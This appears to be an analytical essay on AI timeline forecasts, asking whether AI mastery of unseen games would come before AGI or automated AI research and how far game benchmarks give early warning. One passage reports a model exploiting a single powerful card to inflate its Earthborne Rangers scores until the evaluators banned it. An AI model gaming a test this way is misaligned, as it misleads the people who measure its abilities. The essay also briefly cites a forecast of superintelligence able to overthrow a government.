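Requiring one system to pass every test may also delay the forecast date for reasons unrelated to ability. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2025. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. The Metaculus date has since slipped by almost three years, even though models have improved greatly. Perhaps nobody has much reason to put one system through every test, in which case the ability could exist without anyone having shown it.

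The tests for the "first general AI system" cover academic knowledge, coding and robotics, among other things, but none is a game. A system with the required robotics skills could therefore pass without playing a puzzle game. According to the criteria copied to Manifold, the question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives the February forecast as 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, so the median has moved little during 2026.

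The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition doesn't mention games, but some non-physical jobs, such as testing games, involve playing unfamiliar ones, so this AGI would need at least some skill at them. In the institute's survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting.

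### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, forecasts AI research ability separately from general ability. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher and a top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. A company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

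Every author expects the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the probability that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Only the researcher could clearly arrive before game mastery, because its definition requires no skill at games. TED-AI would also have to beat top experts at games, unless games are among the exceptions allowed by the word "virtually" in its definition.

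In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. A reader's comment on an August AI Futures Project post puts his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at 23%.

The November change was mainly due to a report in which METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

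They then kept only the model's possible futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May made the date later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

All this depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the pace were 1.3 times the historical rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.24 times as fast. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research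 but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic also reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The real rise could be smaller, because the 1.25 figure comes from heavy users of Claude Code and the two surveys averaged the answers differently. In a separate study, METR had measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it considered an underestimate because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part.

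*2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI classed a newer version of Astra as having "High" self-improvement capabilities on 17 November. A month earlier, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said that Google was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. These reports concern research, not games, so they are relevant mainly to the first reading of the forecast, which defines AGI by its ability to do valuable work.

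Other forecasters are less confident about 2027. The November newsletter post *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He is describing AI powerful enough to overthrow a government.

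The table sets the forecasts side by side, with what each requires of an AI at games.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Game playing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random computer games | Alexander's question, June 2026 | 43% for 2028 | Match an unpractised amateur in most games |
| Family board games | Manifold, August 2025 | 51% by 2027, 77% by 2030 | Match a casual player, given the rules |
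| *Portal 2* | Metaculus, November 2025 | May 2029 | Win on the first run |
| *The Talos Principle* | Metaculus, November 2025 | July 2036 | Reach the main ending without knowing the goal |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | Explore *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | None |
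| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Nearly everything top players can do |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Whatever non-physical jobs involve |
| Superintelligence | Christiano, November 2026 | About one third within a year | Not specified |

Whether these dates support the original forecast depends on which game is chosen. General AI in 2032 comes before *The Talos Principle* in 2036, but after *Portal 2*. The 2036 date is also the guess of only seven people, made eight months before the 2032 forecast.

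### How such forecasts have done

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. This record is a reason to give less weight to dates around 2050, though it covers only 18 months.

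Experts have also been badly wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, who expected that by 2026 an AI could learn a randomly chosen game and match a human beginner within ten minutes. They expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051 and to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066.

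By August 2026, however, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them, according to Planned Obsolescence. The researchers had forecast that work of this kind would come forty years after random game playing, but it arrived at about the same time or earlier. This supports the idea that research ability can overtake game playing. But mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof and a model can practise on millions of problems.

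### Why two medians don't give an order

Even perfectly good forecasts for each event wouldn't give the probability that one comes first. Suppose there are three periods in which superintelligence and game mastery could arrive, with these invented probabilities:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Game mastery | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Game mastery reaches 50% by the end of period 1 and superintelligence by the end of period 2. The medians therefore put games first, but they don't show how often the order would be reversed. If the two dates are independent, meaning that learning one tells us nothing about the other, the calculation is:

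- **Superintelligence first:** 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.2) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16
- **Both in the same period:** 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.29
- **Games first:** 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

Superintelligence comes first about one time in six, even though its median is a whole period later.

If superintelligence has to include game mastery, as it does under the usual definition, the probability that superintelligence strictly comes first drops from 0.16 to zero. The definition rules out any future in which a superintelligence exists but AI hasn't yet mastered the games.

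The probability that games come first can change even if the forecasts for the separate events don't. For example, both events could happen in period 1 with probability 0.2 and both in period 3 with probability 0.2. Games could come in period 1 and superintelligence in period 2 with probability 0.3, and games in period 2 and superintelligence in period 3 with probability 0.3. These add up to the figures in the table above, but games now come first with probability 0.6.

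Without the definition, the dates could also be related in a way that favours superintelligence. Companies might reach it early by concentrating on research and neglecting everything else, so that early superintelligence tended to go with late game mastery. The same invented figures allow superintelligence to come first with a probability of up to 0.40:

| How the dates are related | Superintelligence first | Same period | Games first |
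|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Superintelligence includes games, with as few ties as possible | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Superintelligence includes games, with as many ties as possible | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Early superintelligence goes with late game mastery | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The published forecasts are hard to compare because they come from different people, five months apart, and only Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody slows development down. Taken together, they suggest that a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive before an AI that can play a randomly chosen game. The researcher will probably arrive in 2027, while the game player has a 43% chance of existing in 2028.

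The dates are also unlikely to be independent. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, it will probably speed up work on game playing, and its underlying model will probably play better than anything traders had seen by June 2026. The chance of a random game player in 2028 should then be well above 43%. This makes a gap of many years less likely, though it doesn't show which would come first.

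A better forecast would estimate the probability that an AI will finish an unseen hard puzzle game before any company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones. Even Cotra, whose January list covered both games and AI research, gave a separate probability for each, and nobody appears to have opened a market on which will come first.

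## Whether game mastery gives early warning of AGI

Even without a good forecast of whether game mastery or AGI will come first, people who want warning of AGI can watch game results as they come in. A result gives early warning only if it comes before AGI and would have been unlikely if AGI were still far away.

### The cases side by side

These are the main results by general-purpose models, all from 2026:

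| Game | New to the model? | Hard for people? | Help from the harness | Result | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, but the format was public | Not very | Board as text | 62.7%, or 99.9% with reasoning retained (September) | Discovering rules in short games |
| *Earthborne Rangers* | Probably | Yes | Text interface, rulebook, notes | Above the median human (since September) | Improving with practice |
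| *Baba Is You*, second area | No | Fairly | Board as text, undo | 14 of 15 levels (August) | Planning and insight |
| *Pokémon FireRed* | No | No | Screenshots only | Finished (June) | Memory and persistence |
| *Slay the Spire* | Partly, as each run differs | Yes, at the hardest setting | Varies between projects | Over 90% of runs won at the easiest setting, up to 20% at the hardest (October) | Strategy under uncertainty |
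| *Portal* | No | Not very | Pauses and coordinates | Finished (September) | Spatial reasoning |
| *TIS-100* | No | Yes | Game and manual | All 55 puzzles (November) | Programming |

No game in the table was new to the model, hard for most people and silent about its own rules.

*Earthborne Rangers* comes closest. Epoch AI gives each model ten playthroughs of the game's opening, which would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, and counts the better of the last two scores, out of 21 objectives. In July, models barely improved with practice, but since GPT-6 Astra came out, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

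Epoch also ran models with only two playthroughs to find out how much of this comes from practice. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 was reaching five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models gained two or three. This is direct evidence of learning over about as many hours as a hard puzzle game takes. The human comparison is rough, however, because it rests on 13 people from the benchmark makers' own networks, and the models had the rulebook. ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules, but its games last minutes, while *The Witness* takes many hours.

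### How far games lagged behind mathematics and code

| Date | Mathematics and software | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Models win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reasoning models win about a third of newly generated games against trained opponents |
| Early 2026 | Software engineering overtakes Cotra's January forecasts | Every leading model scores under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 |
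| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol solves an old mathematical conjecture | The same model scores 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning retained |

The contrast was sharpest in July. OpenAI had said that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if a network stays connected no matter which single link is removed, some set of loops covers every link exactly twice. It had also said that Sol carried out the final stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own. Alberto asked how such a model could fail at games that he and his readers could beat fairly easily.

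The lag depends on which achievements you compare. Astra's result came about 14 months after the gold medals, counting from the July olympiad, but only five weeks after OpenAI described Sol's success with the conjecture on 29 July. The best ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

Both gaps compare results measured against different human standards. A gold medallist is one of the best school-age mathematicians in the world, while the ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from ordinary people. A fairer counterpart to the gold medal would be finishing an unseen puzzle game that defeats most adults. Nobody appears to have shown an AI doing this by late November 2026, so the lag behind the gold medal was at least 16 months and still growing.

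The July score also exaggerated the weakness, because the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning between turns. Sol had already finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots. OpenAI also cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. One win doesn't establish a win rate, but a model that was hopeless at new games would probably not have won.

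AI has mostly been slower to master games than mathematics and code, though since September it has nearly caught up in some kinds of game. Game mastery could still give warning of AGI, because it only has to come before AGI, not before every other ability. A skill that arrives late could even be the more useful sign, since less would be left to achieve, but it would also leave less time to prepare. If Cotra's 2023 argument is right, game mastery might come only after AI had automated AI research, the event many people most want to be warned about.

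### Do models that are good at games do well elsewhere?

If game scores rose and fell with scores on other benchmarks, a game could replace tests that are harder to run. Benchmarks largely agree on how they rank the same models. Epoch AI measured this agreement for pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

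Studies that look for a single ability underlying models' scores on different tests usually find something like it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites earlier work by Ilić and Gignac in which the average correlation between 12 tests was 0.73 across 591 models.

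The agreement has exceptions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) represents a model's ability in each of 56 subjects as a direction and measures how far each direction points away from general ability. The reported discrepancy corresponds to an angle of about 6° for the median subject and nearly 50° for the most unusual one. Separate tests therefore add little to a general score for most subjects, but a few subjects need them.

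The evidence on games is thinner. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks a large set of scores into components, the first of which captures about half the variation. Balrog, a collection of games, has a weight of 0.27 on this component, close to the highest weight of 0.30, so in this respect it looks like an ordinary test of general ability. The second component is weaker and only borderline significant. It gives a positive weight to a benchmark based on the factory-building game *Factorio* and a negative weight to the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. After accounting for general ability, models that were relatively good at *Factorio* tended to be relatively weak at very hard mathematics.

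*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared game scores with 20 other benchmarks and found that Sokoban scores correlated with mathematics and coding scores. This link is plausible because Sokoban requires long, exact plans, but the comparison covered only eight models. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.94.

High correlations can also mislead, because models improve at almost everything over time. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on nearly any test. As Epoch points out, this raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover many years.

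The ARC scores show a different problem. Among the models that ARC Prize listed from July to November 2026, 19 have scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles. The rank correlation between the two works out at about 0.9. But these three models had similar static scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
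| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness used for each score, and differences between harnesses could explain some of the spread. Even so, a forecaster who knew only the static scores could have guessed roughly how the 19 models would rank at games, but not which could actually play. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) similarly warns that success on static knowledge tests doesn't always carry over to interactive ones.

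### Why the scores move together

Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for the agreement between benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance, so improving it makes the model better at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on each one to meet customer demand. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

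Games are a doubtful indicator of AGI in both a fully deep world and a fully contingent one. In a fully deep world, a game would reveal general ability, but a mathematics exam would too, and it would be quicker to mark. In a fully contingent world, success at games would show only that someone had worked on games.

Games are most useful as a warning in the case between these two, where AGI requires an ability that models could lack and still do well on exams. Learning from experience is the obvious candidate. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ widely, which suggests that many of them lacked something like this ability, though perhaps only in short grid games.

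### The case for watching games

An exam question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, but a player who doesn't know a game's rules has to decide what to find out and which action would reveal it. Feng, Yang and Wang (2026) argue that this active search for information is an important part of intelligence, and they test models on it under a limited budget. In some tasks the model questions a judge to work out the truth, and in others it plays strategic games. The budget matters because a model with unlimited questions could eventually find the answer without choosing them well.

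Success in games is also easy to judge, because a player has either finished the game or not. Judging whether an AI has done good research takes experts, who may disagree. Researchers can also count the actions a player used in a game and compare its first hours with its last, as Epoch did.

*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that an AI able to learn almost any video game as well as a human, with a similar amount of practice, would be a good candidate for strong general reasoning, because varied games require a player to reason about objects, tools and other agents. Both the range of games and the limit on practice matter, because Agent57 would qualify without them.

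When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, ARC Prize (2026) said that the earlier versions had "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs from reasoning models to coding agents. "Tracked" is easier to defend than "predicted", because scores on the first version jumped when OpenAI's reasoning models arrived. The low scores before then were useful for identifying something that models couldn't do, but they didn't indicate when that would change.

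### The case against

Chess and Go are the standard examples of false alarms. People once thought that playing either game well would take general intelligence, but then programs that could do nothing else beat the champions. General models were still weak at chess long afterwards. When Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* came out in December 2025, no frontier model had found the best move in as many as 40% of its freshly generated positions. The two best of the five people who tried a sample scored 75%. A general model's win at a game can therefore be some evidence of AGI even if a specialist program's win at the same game was almost no evidence.

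General models can also become specialists if their developers train them for a known test. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI results when releasing models by December 2025. This gives each company a commercial reason to want a high score. Claude Opus 5 gained much less on the private Witness puzzles, as one would expect if some of its progress came from practising the format.

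A model can also exploit a weakness in a game. Astra's scores in *Earthborne Rangers* first rose sharply because it found a card that let it avoid much of the planning around travel and tiredness. Epoch's best human player had used the same trick, and finding it took some skill, since earlier models had played the card without exploiting its full strength. But Epoch wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model could find one trick, so it banned the card in September.

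Commercial incentives, however, suggest that game mastery could come too late to give early warning. AI companies have many customers for code and very few for an AI that plays puzzle games such as *Stephen's Sausage Roll*. If models improve mainly at what they are trained to do, these companies could automate AI research while their models were still poor at puzzle games.

Games are cheap training material even if nobody pays to watch a model play them. Somebody has to write a problem and reliable tests for a coding task, while a game comes with its own score. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* uses a language model to invent each game and write its code. *Chess Puzzles* uses a simpler method, a program that finds about one suitable position in every five simulated games. A company that wants its models to explore, plan and recover from mistakes can generate as many environments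 as it can afford to run.

This makes companies less likely to neglect games altogether, but it also makes false alarms more likely, because games that are easy to generate for testing are also easy to generate for training.

### How much should a pass change an estimate?

In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years. They also think that if AGI is that close, a model has a 90% chance of passing a particular game test now. How much a pass should change their 20% estimate depends mostly on the chance of passing if AGI is not that close.

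Suppose that chance is 60%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, AGI is near in 20, and the model passes in 18 of those. AGI is further off in the other 80, and the model passes in 48 of them. A pass therefore leaves 66 futures, and AGI is near in 18:

18 / (18 + 48) ≈ 27%

If the chance is only 10%, the model passes in just 8 of the 80 futures where AGI is further off:

18 / (18 + 8) ≈ 69%

A failure lowers the estimated chance that AGI is near. In both cases, the model fails in 2 of the futures where AGI is near. It also fails in 32 of the other futures in the first case and 72 in the second.

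| Chance of passing if AGI is not near | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

Both failures look very informative only because of the assumed 90%. Cotra's argument gives reason to doubt that figure, because she argues that an AI company could be close to AGI while its models were still bad at unfamiliar games. If a model had only a 50% chance of passing with AGI near, and 10% otherwise, a failure would lower the estimate from 20% to 12% instead of 3%. A pass would still raise it to 56%. For people who accept her argument, failures are therefore much less reassuring, but a pass is still informative.

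The speed of progress in 2026 is another reason for doubt, because a model may be unlikely to pass today even if AGI is less than three years away. Someone who treated March's ARC-AGI-3 scores as a failed test and cut their estimate to 3% would have seen a model finish nearly all the games six months later.

If the weaker test were repeated with an independent result, a second pass would raise the estimate from 27% to 36%. But the correlations between benchmarks suggest that results are far from independent, so a second pass would probably add less. If any model that passes the first test would also pass the second, the estimate stays at 27%.

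Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 probably belongs nearer the 60% row than the 10% row. The games were new, but the format had been public for months, and companies could generate as much practice material for it as they wanted. A result from when the test launched might have belonged nearer the 10% row.

### What would make a pass more informative

Making the test harder helps only if the added difficulty is a much bigger obstacle for a narrowly trained model than for a general one. Suppose the stronger test also required quick reactions, and this halved the chance of passing, to 45% if AGI is near and 5% if it isn't. A pass would still raise the estimate to 69%, but a failure would leave it at 13% instead of 3%, because a slow model can fail however well it reasons.

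The secret game behind Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* is hard to practise for, but the puzzles ask only for the best next move, so the model has no rules to discover by playing. A set of quite different games, such as a programming puzzle with new instructions and a three-dimensional world with unexplained symbols, would be harder to prepare for because training on one genre would help with only part of the test.

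The harness should be generic, and a limit on actions or attempts would make it harder to win by guessing.

The games should also be long enough for early discoveries to matter later. Epoch's comparison of ten playthroughs with two is a good template because it can distinguish a player that improves from one that started out strong. A puzzle version could introduce a rule in the first hour and require players to combine it with others in an unexpected way in the eighth. The games should also be too hard for many adults. A company can train a model on thousands of easy grid games, but it has far fewer examples of puzzles that most people can't solve.

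Such a test would soon stop being useful. The format becomes familiar even if the games don't leak, so testers need new games for each generation of models. A program can produce another hundred chess positions overnight, but a good puzzle game can take a designer years to make.
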